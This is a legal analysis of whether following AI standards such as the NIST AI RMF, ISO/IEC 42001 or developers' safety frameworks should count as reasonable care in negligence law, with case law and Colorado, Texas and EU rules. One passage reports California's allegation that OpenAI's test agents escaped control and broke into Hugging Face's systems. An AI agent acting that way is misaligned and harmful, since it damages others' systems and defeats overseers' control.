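# Should compliance with AI standards establish reasonable care in law?

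## How courts weigh compliance with a standard in a negligence case

A person injured by an artificial intelligence (AI) system can sue the company that built it or the company that used it. The suit will often depend on whether that company took reasonable care, meaning the caution that a reasonable person or company would have used in the same circumstances. Increasingly, AI companies can respond with documents showing that they followed a published standard.

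There are three main views of how much compliance with a standard should count. A court can treat compliance as evidence, which a jury weighs along with everything else. A legislature can make it a rebuttable presumption, so that the court assumes the company took reasonable care unless the injured person proves otherwise. Or a legislature can create a safe harbor, which bars liability once the company has met a stated condition. Without a statute, judges have nearly always treated compliance only as evidence.

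Three kinds of document come up most often. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI RMF) in 2023 as voluntary guidance on handling AI risks. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard also published in 2023, covers how an organization manages its AI work, and auditors can certify a company against it. A safety framework is a developer's own published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them.

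### Negligence and the Hand formula

To win a negligence claim, the injured person (the plaintiff) must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, that the breach caused the injury, and that the injury is of a kind that courts compensate. Standards matter mainly to the question of breach. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that a company owes a duty of care to everyone its activities foreseeably endanger, whether or not they have a contract. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that judge-made law of this kind will largely govern the most advanced AI developers until legislatures regulate more heavily.

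The best-known account of breach is a formula that the federal appeals judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbor. It compares the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. If B is less than P times L, a reasonable person takes the precaution. For a precaution that only reduces a risk, P is the reduction in probability.

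Suppose a company follows the NIST AI RMF but skips a $200,000 test before releasing its system. The test would have cut the chance of a $10 million injury by five percentage points, reducing the expected loss to other people by $500,000. Under the formula, the company should have run the test because it cost less than the expected loss it would have prevented. If the injury then happens, a jury may find the company negligent even though it complied with the standard.

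The test breaks even if it reduces the risk by two percentage points, since two percent of $10 million is $200,000, the price of the test. The company's records might help its defense if they show that, before release, its engineers had good grounds to expect a reduction of only one point. The test would then have looked worth only $100,000, and skipping it would have been defensible.

The plaintiff would also have to prove causation. If the test would have cut the risk from six percent to one, it would have prevented five out of six such injuries, and a jury could readily conclude that it would have prevented this one. A cut from 20 percent to 15 reduces the expected harm by the same amount but prevents only one injury in four, which falls short of the more-likely-than-not proof that civil courts ordinarily require. Real cases seldom have figures this precise, and jurors mostly weigh the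 same considerations without doing the arithmetic.

### The tugs without radios

Fifteen years before the formula, the same judge had dealt with a defendant who argued, in effect, that nobody else took the precaution either. *The T.J. Hooper* (Hand, 1932) concerned two tugs, the *Hooper* and the *Montrose*, each towing three coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York in March 1928. They passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered, around midnight on March 8 in fair weather. A gale arose the next day, and the last barge in each tow sank off New Jersey.

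The weather bureau at Arlington broadcast forecasts at ten in the morning and ten at night. Four other tows had put in at the breakwater that afternoon because of the morning forecast or a similar report. The evening forecast was worse, with winds becoming "fresh to strong." The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* missed it because the only radios aboard were the masters' private sets, and neither worked. The master of the *Montrose* testified that he would certainly have taken shelter if he had received such a report.

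Hand rejected the defense that the towing business had not generally adopted radios. Common practice is usually prudent, he wrote, but a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices," so a trade can never set its own test. Courts must decide what care requires, and some precautions are so plainly necessary that even universal neglect does not excuse omitting them. A suitable radio cost little, worked reliably if the crew maintained it, and brought warnings that a tug could get no other way. Hand was already weighing the factors he later put into an algebraic formula.

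Lawyers often quote the passage, but it is broader than the case required. Hand then found "no custom at all" about radios, since one towing line equipped its tugs and the others left the matter to their crews. He reasoned that when some operators had thought the device necessary, a court could at least say they were right and "the others too slack." This narrower reasoning may matter more for AI, where practice differs between developers. If one laboratory runs a safety test routinely, its rivals will find it hard to argue that the test was too unusual or too expensive.

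### What compliance proves and what a breach proves

Courts have developed two rules around Hand's opinion. The first covers industry custom, which is what companies in a trade commonly do, whether written down or not. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) reports that courts let jurors hear about custom and often instruct them that compliance is meaningful but not conclusive. Under the second rule, courts treat compliance with government regulation the same way. In *Walter Family Grain Growers*, a Washington appeals court rejected the argument that the applicable regulations set the standard of care. Compliance with formal standards is not conclusive either. In *Bhoodai*, a federal court in Georgia found a set of ISO standards trustworthy and relevant, but still made them only one factor for the jury.

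Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts generally treat failure to follow safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, while they treat compliance with regulation as necessary but not sufficient for avoiding liability. This makes sense because a company that skipped a standard precaution has to explain why, when its competitors found it affordable and worthwhile. Taking the precaution shows only that the company kept up with its trade, and the whole trade may be lagging. Even so, failure to meet a standard is rarely enough by itself for the plaintiff to win.

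Lawyers at Hogan Lovells warn that plaintiffs may also cite a company's own internal AI policies and aspirational public statements as the standard it failed to meet.

Compliance helps a defendant more when the plaintiff seeks punitive damages, which courts award to punish especially bad conduct. In *Hernandez v. Crown Equipment*, a federal judge in Georgia threw out such a claim because the forklift met the relevant industry and workplace-safety standards. The company in the invented example could therefore expect the jury to hear that it followed the NIST AI RMF. It could expect this evidence to help somewhat on breach and more against a charge of recklessness, but not to persuade a judge to end the case.

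Hurwitz and Lu suspect that AI standards deserve less weight than older ones. Custom is persuasive because it reflects what a trade has learned from its accidents, and a young trade has learned little. But they also think that courts, without a familiar measure of safe AI development, may be tempted to accept a recognized framework as good enough, if only because the alternative is an open-ended inquiry.

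### Malpractice, statutes and federal law

In three areas of law, a standard can do more than inform the jury. Medical malpractice law is the most favorable to defendants. Courts largely define the care a doctor owes by what doctors in good standing ordinarily do, and other doctors usually have to testify about what that is. If courts treated AI developers the same way, following accepted practice would be close to a full defense.

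The argument for deferring to AI companies' practices, as courts defer to doctors', rests on expertise. Few jurors can judge a fine-tuning procedure any better than a surgical technique. But deference to doctors also rests on licensing. A state board can discipline a bad doctor whatever happens in court, while AI engineers have no licensing board. Hurwitz and Lu draw a comparison with the device makers' representatives who advise surgeons in operating rooms. It is hard to justify holding these representatives to a professional standard, because they have no medical license, but also hard to justify a lesser one, because they may know the device better than the surgeon does. Hurwitz and Lu think the lack of such institutions for AI may make courts less willing to presume that AI companies' practices are reasonable. That seems right, because expert witnesses can give jurors the technical knowledge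 they lack without letting a handful of competing firms set their own standard of care.

The doctrine of negligence per se mostly helps plaintiffs. If a defendant broke a safety statute, and the legislature meant the statute to protect people like the plaintiff from that kind of harm, the violation can establish breach without further argument. The textbook case is driving at night without the headlights that state law required. The violation must also be connected to the injury. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), New York's highest court refused to let a jury infer negligence merely because the man who treated the plaintiff had no license. Obeying a statute, however, does not prove that the defendant was careful. The NIST AI RMF is voluntary, so a company breaks no law by ignoring it, and the doctrine could apply only if a legislature made the framework mandatory.

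Of the three doctrines, only federal preemption can end a case against a company that complied. Congress can displace state injury law, either expressly or by creating a scheme that state suits would obstruct. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court blocked certain suits over medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved before sale. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), it blocked a claim that a car should have had an airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several restraint systems. But in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court allowed a suit over a drug warning to proceed even though the FDA closely regulated drug labels. Judges look for clear evidence that Congress or the regulator meant to displace state law, and voluntary guidance provides none. According to a Bloomberg Government commentary, *Trump's Order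 Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026), President Trump's executive order against state AI regulation has not freed companies from liability in court either.

### A survey of 107 cases

To see what judges do with this textbook doctrine, Hurwitz and Lu searched the legal database Westlaw for reported technology cases, using terms such as "industry standard" in the same sentence as "liability," or "safer alternative design" together with the names of standards bodies. They reviewed the results by hand and kept the 107 cases in which the court substantively discussed how a standard affected its decision. These cases involved ladders, forklifts, power lines and car parts, among many other things.

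They acknowledge that the sample is not comprehensive, mixes states with different law, and is too small for statistical analysis. After preparing case summaries and outlines, they gave these to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, asked it to look for further patterns, and had it draft the two parts of the article that report the survey and apply it to AI. One of them then revised the draft. The article still contains errors. One footnote cites "Estate of Hicks v. Church Ins. Co.," which combines two separate cases that appear correctly elsewhere in the article. Another, in a part that they do not describe as ChatGPT's draft, quotes the phrase "collective and cumulative learning" as Hand's reasoning in *The T.J. Hooper*, but the opinion does not contain it. Anyone relying on a particular citation should check it. The main result is more reliable because it agrees with the long-standing rules on custom and regulation.

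Compliance with a standard is almost never conclusive. Where it was, a legislature or federal law had usually made it so. In *Taylor v. SmithKline Beecham* (2003), for example, Michigan's highest court applied a statute, since repealed, that shielded makers of federally approved drugs from liability, with certain exceptions. In other cases, the parties mostly fought over what the jury should hear. One issue was whether the standard applied to the defendant. Some courts kept federal workplace-safety rules out of suits against manufacturers because the rules address employers. Another was whether the standard existed at the time. Mississippi's highest court would not accept an electrical standard published in 1975 as proof, by itself, of what was widely known in 1974. Both issues will come up often with AI, because different companies may train a model, build a product on it and deploy it,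 and the system may have changed several times since the accident.

However, a survey of written opinions shows what judges allow jurors to consider, but not much about how jurors weigh it. A defendant with extensive evidence of compliance may win jury trials far more often than the phrase "almost never conclusive" suggests, or may settle for less money.

Hurwitz and Lu predict that AI standards will matter first as evidence. They expect expert witnesses to use them to explain what competent development looks like, and plaintiffs to use them to show that a precaution was feasible. They do not expect courts in the near term to treat any AI standard as the definition of care or as a safe harbor.

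### When the jury never hears about the standard

In one state, compliance may not even count as evidence in one kind of claim. Michael Sullivan was badly hurt when the platform of a six-foot mobile scaffold gave way beneath him, and he sued the manufacturer, Werner, and the retailer, Lowe's. The defendants' expert was ready to testify that the design met federal workplace rules and the voluntary standards of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), but the trial judge excluded all of this evidence. Defense counsel also had to cover the certification stickers on a sample scaffold before the jurors examined it. The jury awarded Sullivan $2.5 million.

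In *Sullivan v. Werner Company*, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of evidence that a scaffold met a standard. Justice Mundy (2023) reasoned that a design-defect claim under strict liability concerns the product, that a seller can be liable even after taking "all possible care," and that proof of compliance would draw jurors' attention to the manufacturer's conduct and to another body's opinion of the design. The court could presumably still admit evidence of the features that made the scaffold compliant.

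Hurwitz and Lu present this as the court's holding, but only three of the six justices joined Mundy's opinion. Justice Donohue (2023), in a separate opinion in *Sullivan v. Werner Company*, agreed with the result because the defendants had told the trial judge nothing about how ANSI standards are developed. Donohue cited a case about ladders in which an association of manufacturers and suppliers had funded the standard and each company judged its own compliance on an honor system. Donohue called a bare statement that a product complied "meaningless" to a court deciding whether the evidence was relevant. The remaining two justices dissented. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in its filing in *Sullivan v. Werner Co*, had urged the court to let juries consider such evidence, as nearly every other state does. Pennsylvania is one of two states that do not, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's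 note *Pennsylvania Stays in a Minority of Two States*.

The decision does not change the rule for negligence, because Sullivan had dropped his negligence claim at trial. But it gives plaintiffs a reason to frame an AI injury as a product defect where they can. In a Pennsylvania product defect case, the company in the invented example could probably tell jurors how its system behaved and what safeguards it had, but not that it had followed the NIST AI RMF.

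A federal court in Florida took the more usual approach in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a suit over a crash involving Tesla's driver-assistance system. Tesla wanted to cite SAE J3016, an engineering society's classification of driving automation, to show that its system was "level 2" and so required the driver's full attention. The plaintiffs objected that this would prejudice the jury. In an order that Hurwitz and Lu quote, the court found no undue prejudice and let Tesla use the standard. In August 2025 the jury nevertheless ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million. The case is only a partial guide, because J3016 defines terms and doesn't set a level of safety, but it does show that a defendant can have a standard admitted and still lose.

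### Whether courts already use the NIST framework

Some writers on AI policy think the law has already moved further. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?*, an article for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, states in its opening summary that courts "are already using" frameworks like the NIST AI RMF to define the standard of care. The body of the article claims only that courts can use them.

The citations support only the weaker claim. For negligence, Fryc relies on a 2000 South Carolina decision against a school district and a 2012 ruling about a cruise line. The cases on punitive damages involve car and tire makers. The only cited case about AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, brought over the death of a teenager who had used a companion chatbot. Fryc cites it to show that plaintiffs are suing on a product-defect theory, which has nothing to do with the NIST framework. Fryc also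 writes that following NIST or ISO standards "can prove dispositive in most strict liability cases," which is hard to reconcile with either the survey or *Sullivan*.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) similarly maintains that voluntary AI standards "already carry legal force" through injury law. It relies on the tugboat case, which fits the claim poorly. Hand's opinion explains why a company can be liable even when it follows industry practice, and it gives no special standing to a document that the industry has agreed on. The paper's sentence on the NIST framework refers to "potential legal weight," which is more accurate.

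As of December 2026, there is no well-known ruling in which a court measured an AI company's care against the NIST AI RMF, though an unreported trial court order could exist. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, wrote this year that courts are "likely to assemble" a benchmark for AI from a patchwork of sources. One reason for the lack of rulings is that early cases tend to end before a court has to decide the question. In *Garcia*, the judge let key claims go forward in May 2025, and by January 2026 the parties had reached a mediated settlement on undisclosed terms.

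## What following NIST, ISO or a developer's own framework shows about care

What a jury can conclude from a company's compliance with a standard depends on what the company had to do in order to comply.

### The NIST framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers a company's policies, training and lines of responsibility. "Map" covers what the system is for, whom it could hurt, and how likely and how serious the harm is. "Measure" covers testing and monitoring, and "manage" covers what the company does about the risks it has found, including whether it releases the system.

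The functions break down into 72 subcategories, most of them a sentence or two long. MAP 1.5 reads, in full, "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." Under MEASURE 2.6, a company regularly evaluates its system for safety risks and demonstrates that the remaining risk does not exceed its tolerance. Neither contains a number, and NIST states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance," which it defines as an organization's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. That definition suits a bank deciding how much of its own money to lend better than an AI company whose risks fall on strangers. Where no law or industry guideline sets a tolerance, NIST tells companies to define a "reasonable" one, but the court still has to decide what was reasonable.

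The NIST AI RMF is voluntary, and companies may pick the categories that suit them. NIST writes that "actions do not constitute a checklist." A company that says it followed the framework may have worked through all 72 subcategories or only a few. No body certifies compliance, so the evidence will usually be the company's own documents, perhaps with a consultant or expert witness to match them to the subcategories. NIST also put off evaluating whether the framework makes AI systems more trustworthy, so in 2023 it could only describe the benefits it expected.

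Some passages are firmer. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the framework that the agency also publishes separately, says companies should stop development and deployment when the risk is unacceptable, for example when severe harm is already occurring. A plaintiff could make good use of that passage, but only in an extreme case.

The Generative AI Profile, which NIST released in July 2024 as a companion document for systems that produce text, images and other content, is more concrete. It lists 12 risks and just over 200 suggested actions. If a company skipped one of these actions, a plaintiff could cite the profile to show that the precaution was known and feasible. But NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, the agency's main web page on the subject, presents the actions as proposals for organizations to fit to their own goals and priorities.

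NIST is revising version 1.0 of its framework. According to a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. In April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. No revised framework appears to be out as of December 2026. Removing those references would hardly affect a typical injury case, but it weakens any claim that the framework simply records what the industry has learned about safety.

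### ISO/IEC 42001 and its audits

ISO/IEC 42001 is more formal. Clauses 4 to 10 require a company to define the scope of its AI management system, commit its leadership, plan for risks, provide resources, carry out the plan, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. Clause 6, on planning, matters most for negligence. The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, assesses its risks against those criteria and chooses how to treat the risks. It also plans how to assess the effects of its AI systems on individuals and society. Management must then approve the treatment plan and accept whatever risk remains.

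Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls. Under one of them, A.6.2.4, a company defines and documents how it will verify that an AI system meets its specification and validate that it suits its purpose. The company compares its controls with the list and writes a statement of applicability, which gives its reasons for including some and leaving out others. A plaintiff's lawyer should ask for this document early, because it may explain in the company's own words why the company did not take a precaution.

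Companies are certified by certification bodies they hire, not by ISO itself. The certifier's auditors first review the company's documents, then interview staff and sample records to see whether the company does what the documents describe. A certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks in between. National accreditation bodies, such as ANAB in the United States and UKAS in Britain, assess the certifiers, and since 2025 they have had a dedicated standard for this work, ISO/IEC 42006. Certifiers can also operate without accreditation, and a certificate's scope may leave out the product that caused the injury, so a court should ask about both.

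Unlike a company's own claim to follow NIST, an accredited certificate is evidence that an outsider has checked that the management system existed and that people used it. But the auditors do not test whether the AI model hurts people, and accredited certifiers must not let clients use the certification mark in a way that suggests that a product is certified.

The company also chooses and pays its auditor. In a public comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, the nonprofit The Future Society warned of "liability-washing," in which companies commission outside audits to evade liability. NTIA quoted the comment in *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), a chapter of its report on AI accountability. A jury can rarely see why a company commissioned an audit, but a court can more easily find out what the auditor was hired to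 examine.

### What a good process can prove

The NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 are process standards, which describe how an organization should manage risk but don't set a level of safety that the product must reach. Federal brake rules are an outcome standard because they require a car to stop within a set distance from a given speed. A jury can therefore learn something about the car from proof that it met the brake rule. From proof that a developer met ISO/IEC 42001, the jury learns how the developer manages risk.

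Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, argues that the law should judge the people who design, test and maintain AI systems. According to Choi, rules that look only at the technology let engineers distance themselves from the harm they cause others. On this view, a company's records are central evidence in a negligence case. They can show that the company looked for foreseeable risks, put someone in charge of them and wrote down its decisions before anyone was hurt. Hurwitz and Lu expect plaintiffs to ask whether a company had "a defensible safety process at all," and a company with no records would struggle to answer.

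Records can also help the injured person. NTIA points out that people harmed by AI often cannot prove, or even recognize, that a system caused the harm, and that documentation can help them trace it to the system.

But a company can follow a careful process and still make a careless decision. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found critical safety problems persisted in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster despite formal compliance procedures. They want the next version of the NIST AI RMF to make companies document the trade-offs they accept and their reasons. The records would then be more informative, but the company would still choose the trade-offs. Proof of compliance therefore cannot show that a product was safe enough or that a particular test was unnecessary. Those judgments require evidence about the product and the test.

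Choi considers the NIST AI RMF too vague to settle what care requires. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to "human judgment" and acknowledges that experts do not agree on how to measure the risks. Choi is more hopeful about later standards, because commercial developers are few and use similar techniques. In the meantime, Choi suggests that the malpractice rule for doctors might suit AI developers better than ordinary reasonable care, because it allows several accepted schools of practice, even when they strongly disagree. Choi argues that this rule would still provide some oversight, since experts would have to testify about industry practice and courts could condemn obviously unacceptable conduct.

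A drawback of the proposal is that, under the doctors' rule, the company in the earlier example could win by finding one respectable group of developers who also skip the test, even though the test was worth more than it cost. Where a field has no agreed way to measure safety, the least demanding respectable group would in effect set the level of care for everyone.

### Safety frameworks and the company's own word

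A developer's own safety framework can be much more specific than either standard. It may name a dangerous capability, the tests for it and the safeguards that must be in place before release. The people who write it know the models better than any standards committee does. The company also chose its commitments, and may have used them to win the trust of customers and governments. If courts take these commitments seriously, outsiders have more reason to believe them. These are good reasons to let a jury see the framework, particularly when the company broke it.

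The case for treating compliance as proof of care is weaker for a developer's own framework than for NIST or ISO standards, because the defendant wrote the framework and can rewrite it. For example, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause if its models' capabilities outran its ability to meet its own safety requirements. In February 2026 it adopted a new version without the unilateral commitment to pause, reasoning that the world could end up less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones carried on.

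That argument may be right, and Anthropic made the change in public. But after February, the company could train a model in circumstances that would once have required a pause and still comply with its framework, even if the risk to other people had not changed. A plaintiff could still offer the older version as evidence that Anthropic once considered such a pause workable. If a legislature made compliance with a developer's own framework a defense, however, the defense would presumably depend on the version in force.

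Hurwitz and Lu found that courts mostly treat a company's internal policies as they treat outside standards. They cite *Commonwealth v. Angelo Todesca Corp.* (2006), a Massachusetts criminal case in which the prosecution had to prove negligence. A company's dump truck had reversed into a police officer and killed him. The truck had no working backup alarm, although the company's safety rules required one. The state's highest court let the jury treat the breach of those rules as evidence of negligence.

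A plaintiff may go further and argue that, by adopting a policy, the company took on a legal duty to follow it. That argument is harder to win because, as Hurwitz and Lu report, courts usually want proof that someone relied on the company's undertaking or that it increased the risk. A person who has never heard of a developer's safety framework will find reliance hard to prove.

Judges also worry about discouraging strict policies. Suppose one developer promises ten tests and runs nine, while a rival promises five and runs all five. If breaking a policy automatically counted as negligence, only the first developer would be liable, even though it tested more. It would then have a reason to promise less, or to replace "will" with "may." In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), where a customer had slipped on a wet floor, Indiana's highest court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had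 told jurors that the store's manual tended to show what the store itself recognized as ordinary care. The court reasoned that a company may hold itself to a higher standard than the law does, and that the law should not discourage it from trying.

The Indiana approach seems right for AI. The jury can see the framework and hear that the company broke it, but the judge should also explain that the promise may have exceeded what the law required. Developers are less likely to stop publishing frameworks now that California requires the largest ones to publish them. But developers still decide how much to promise, so they may still water down their commitments.

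### California's complaint against OpenAI

In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a July incident in which AI agents the company was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI allegedly used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. California also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and that the company has since admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

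California alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies." California does not name the policies in that allegation, so it is not specifically alleging that OpenAI broke its Preparedness Framework, the company's published safety framework.

The suit's caption cites California's unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute, so it isn't an ordinary negligence claim either. Under the unfair competition law, the gap between what OpenAI promised and what it did can matter because the promise misled people, even if the promised precautions went beyond reasonable care. Hurwitz and Lu found a similar use of standards in *Herrera v. Sherrill*, where a court allowed expert opinion that a company had advertised compliance with a technical standard without testing for it. A company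 worried about being held to its own framework must therefore consider consumer protection law as well as negligence.

Florida's suit against OpenAI over ChatGPT may be more informative about reasonable care. The state sued in June 2026 for common-law negligence, as well as strict liability, misrepresentation and nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

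### Could the company comply and still skip the test?

Suppose the company in the example knew before release that the test would cut the chance of the $10 million injury from six percent to one percent.

Under the NIST AI RMF, the company would record the likelihood and size of the harm (MAP 5.1) and its own risk tolerance (MAP 1.5), which it might set at ten percent for an injury of this kind. Under MEASURE 1.1, companies should start with the most significant risks, but they can also document the risks that they "will not – or cannot" measure. MANAGE 1.3 lists accepting a risk as a possible response, alongside mitigating, transferring and avoiding it. The company would then document the remaining risk to users (MANAGE 1.4) and release the system.

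In reply, the plaintiff could quote two passages. NIST writes that "AI systems should be tested before their deployment," and MEASURE 2.6 requires the company to demonstrate that the system is safe. If the company had run no tests at all, it would find it hard to claim that it had complied. But NIST does not list the tests that a company must run, and MEASURE 2.6 compares the remaining risk with the tolerance that the company chose. A company that ran other tests could therefore plausibly claim to have complied. The plaintiff could answer that a ten percent tolerance was never reasonable, but that is an argument about negligence, which the NIST AI RMF does not resolve.

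ISO/IEC 42001 also leaves a company room to omit the test. The company would assess the risk against its own criteria under clause 6, and its management would formally accept the remaining risk. Under control A.6.2.4, the company would choose and document its methods of checking the system, which need not include this test. An auditor would have clear grounds to object if the company's own plan had included the test and nobody had run it.

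With a safety framework, the answer depends on what the company wrote. Many frameworks deal with catastrophes such as mass-casualty attacks, and a $10 million injury may fall well below their thresholds. The company could then follow its framework without considering this test. If the company had promised the test in its framework, skipping it would be a breach unless the company had amended the promise first.

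Good records could even make the company's position worse. A thorough file would contain the six percent, the $10 million, the test's expected benefit and price, and a manager's signature accepting the risk. An auditor might find nothing wrong with that file, but the plaintiff's lawyer could read it to the jury as proof that the company knew the test was worth running and decided not to pay for it.

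## Presumptions and defenses written into law: Colorado, Texas and the European Union

A legislature can give compliance more weight than judges usually do. In 2024, Colorado passed an AI act that gave a legal advantage to companies that followed the NIST AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001. Other states used the act as a model, but it never took effect. A related Texas law has been in force since January 1, 2026, and the European Union (EU) has its own rules. None of these laws lets a company defeat an ordinary negligence suit by showing that it followed a standard.

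### Colorado's presumption and its separate defense

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) dealt with discrimination, not physical injury. It required companies that built or used AI for important decisions, such as who gets a job, a loan or a home, to use reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination. The act also contained two rules that could benefit a company and are easy to confuse.

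The first was a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. A company qualified for it by carrying out the act's own duties, plus any that the state attorney general added, and did not have to follow an outside standard. A developer had to give customers documentation of its system's limits and testing, publish a summary of its high-risk systems, and report discrimination risks to the attorney general within 90 days of learning of them.

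A deployer, meaning a company that used such a system, had to run a risk management program, assess the system's impact at least once a year and notify the people affected. Only the first duty referred to outside frameworks. The program had to be reasonable in light of the NIST AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or a similar framework, as well as the company's size and how it used the system. A deployer that followed the NIST framework closely but skipped the yearly assessment would have lost the presumption.

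The attorney general could have answered by showing that the company had neglected one of its duties, or by proving that it was careless despite performing them all. The act did not specify how much proof the second answer needed.

The second rule was an affirmative defense, which a defendant must prove and which defeats the claim even if a violation occurred. The company had to show both that it found the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review and fixed it, and that it otherwise complied with a recognized framework. That framework could be the NIST AI RMF "and" ISO/IEC 42001, an equivalent, or one that the attorney general had designated. Read literally, the "and" required a company relying on the two named documents to comply with both.

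The Colorado General Assembly limited both rules to enforcement actions by the attorney general and gave individuals no right to sue under the act. A person injured by an AI system could still have sued for negligence, and the company could not have used either rule in that suit.

### The repeal

Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 despite reservations. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the state later postponed its start from February 1 to June 30, 2026. In April 2026 the AI company xAI sued to block it, arguing that parts of it violated constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and the US Justice Department joined the case. The attorney general agreed not to enforce the act while the court considered xAI's request, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

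On May 14, 2026, Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which replaced the act with a narrower one. From January 1, 2027, companies must tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them, explain bad outcomes, and offer corrections and human review. The new law has no duty of reasonable care, so it has no presumption that a company met one. It also doesn't mention NIST or ISO. Legislators wrote that complying with it is no defense to breaking another law.

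Colorado's presumption is no longer current law. Because nobody ever used it, it offers no evidence of how hard such a presumption is to rebut.

### What Texas actually protects

The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (HB 149) mostly bans deliberate misuse. A company may not, for example, deploy an AI system with the intent to encourage suicide, or build one with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. The attorney general enforces these bans and must first give the company 60 days to fix a violation. The penalty for a violation the company cannot fix is up to $200,000.

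Section 552.105(c) creates a rebuttable presumption that a company used the reasonable care that the chapter requires. The company does not have to follow a standard, or show anything else, to get the presumption. The presumption may have little effect, because most of the bans require intent and the attorney general will usually have to prove more than carelessness.

NIST appears in a different provision, section 552.105(e)(2), which protects a defendant that discovers a violation in one of four ways:

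- through feedback from someone who believes a violation has occurred
- through testing, including adversarial testing
- by following a state agency's guidelines
- through an internal review, if the company also substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognized framework

Section 552.105(e)(2) of the Texas law protects a company that discovers its own violation in one of several listed ways, and only the last of these depends on a framework. A company whose own testers find a violation is therefore protected even if it has never opened a NIST document, while a company that follows the NIST profile closely is not protected if it never notices the violation and the attorney general finds it first.

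The common summary, "comply with NIST and you are safe," is therefore wrong about both companies. Fryc makes this mistake by describing the Texas law as a defense for companies "that comply with NIST's AI RMF" or a similar framework. Unlike Colorado's defense, the Texas provision does not expressly require the company to fix what it found, though a court may be reluctant to protect a company that discovered a violation and did not fix it.

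Neither rule applies to private negligence suits. The presumption covers only the care required under the chapter, and the discovery provision covers only actions that the attorney general brings under that section.

Texas has an older presumption that applies when injured people sue. Under its product liability statute, courts presume that a manufacturer is not liable for a design that met a mandatory federal safety standard covering the risk. The injured person can rebut the presumption by proving that the standard was inadequate to protect the public, or that the manufacturer withheld or misrepresented relevant information when the government was setting it. The NIST AI RMF is voluntary, so following it would not trigger this presumption.

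### Bills in other states

Most attempts to pass similar laws elsewhere have failed. Virginia's legislature passed HB 2094, with a presumption much like Colorado's, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it in March 2025. Connecticut's Senate passed versions of SB 2 in 2024 and 2025, but CT Mirror (2025) reported that the House speaker declined to call a vote either time because Governor Ned Lamont had threatened a veto. Connecticut instead enacted SB 5 in May 2026. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, note that its rules on AI in employment require disclosure but not risk assessments. The Washington State Legislature's *Substitute House Bill 2157* (2026) would have let individuals sue over AI discrimination, with a presumption of reasonable care in those suits, though the bill itself offered them only court orders and legal fees. An amendment proposed in the Washington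 State Legislature would have presumed full compliance for any company that followed NIST or ISO, which is close to what people wrongly say Texas law does. According to LegiScan's *WA HB2157* (2026), the bill died in the House, with its last action in February. Bills in Illinois (SB 3502 and SB 3590), Maryland (HB 712) and Vermont (H.792) would have protected companies in product liability suits. Maryland's session ended with its bill no further than a February 2026 hearing, and Vermont's ended with its bill still in committee. Neither Illinois bill appears to have become law.

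### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must meet requirements on risk management, data, accuracy and human oversight. Article 40 creates a presumption of conformity, which means that if a system meets a harmonised standard, regulators presume it satisfies the legal requirements that the standard covers, but no others. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request, and the presumption applies only once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

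A regulator can rebut the presumption by showing that the system fails a requirement of the AI Act despite meeting the standard. The presumption covers only those requirements, so it does not establish in a national court that the company took reasonable care toward an injured person.

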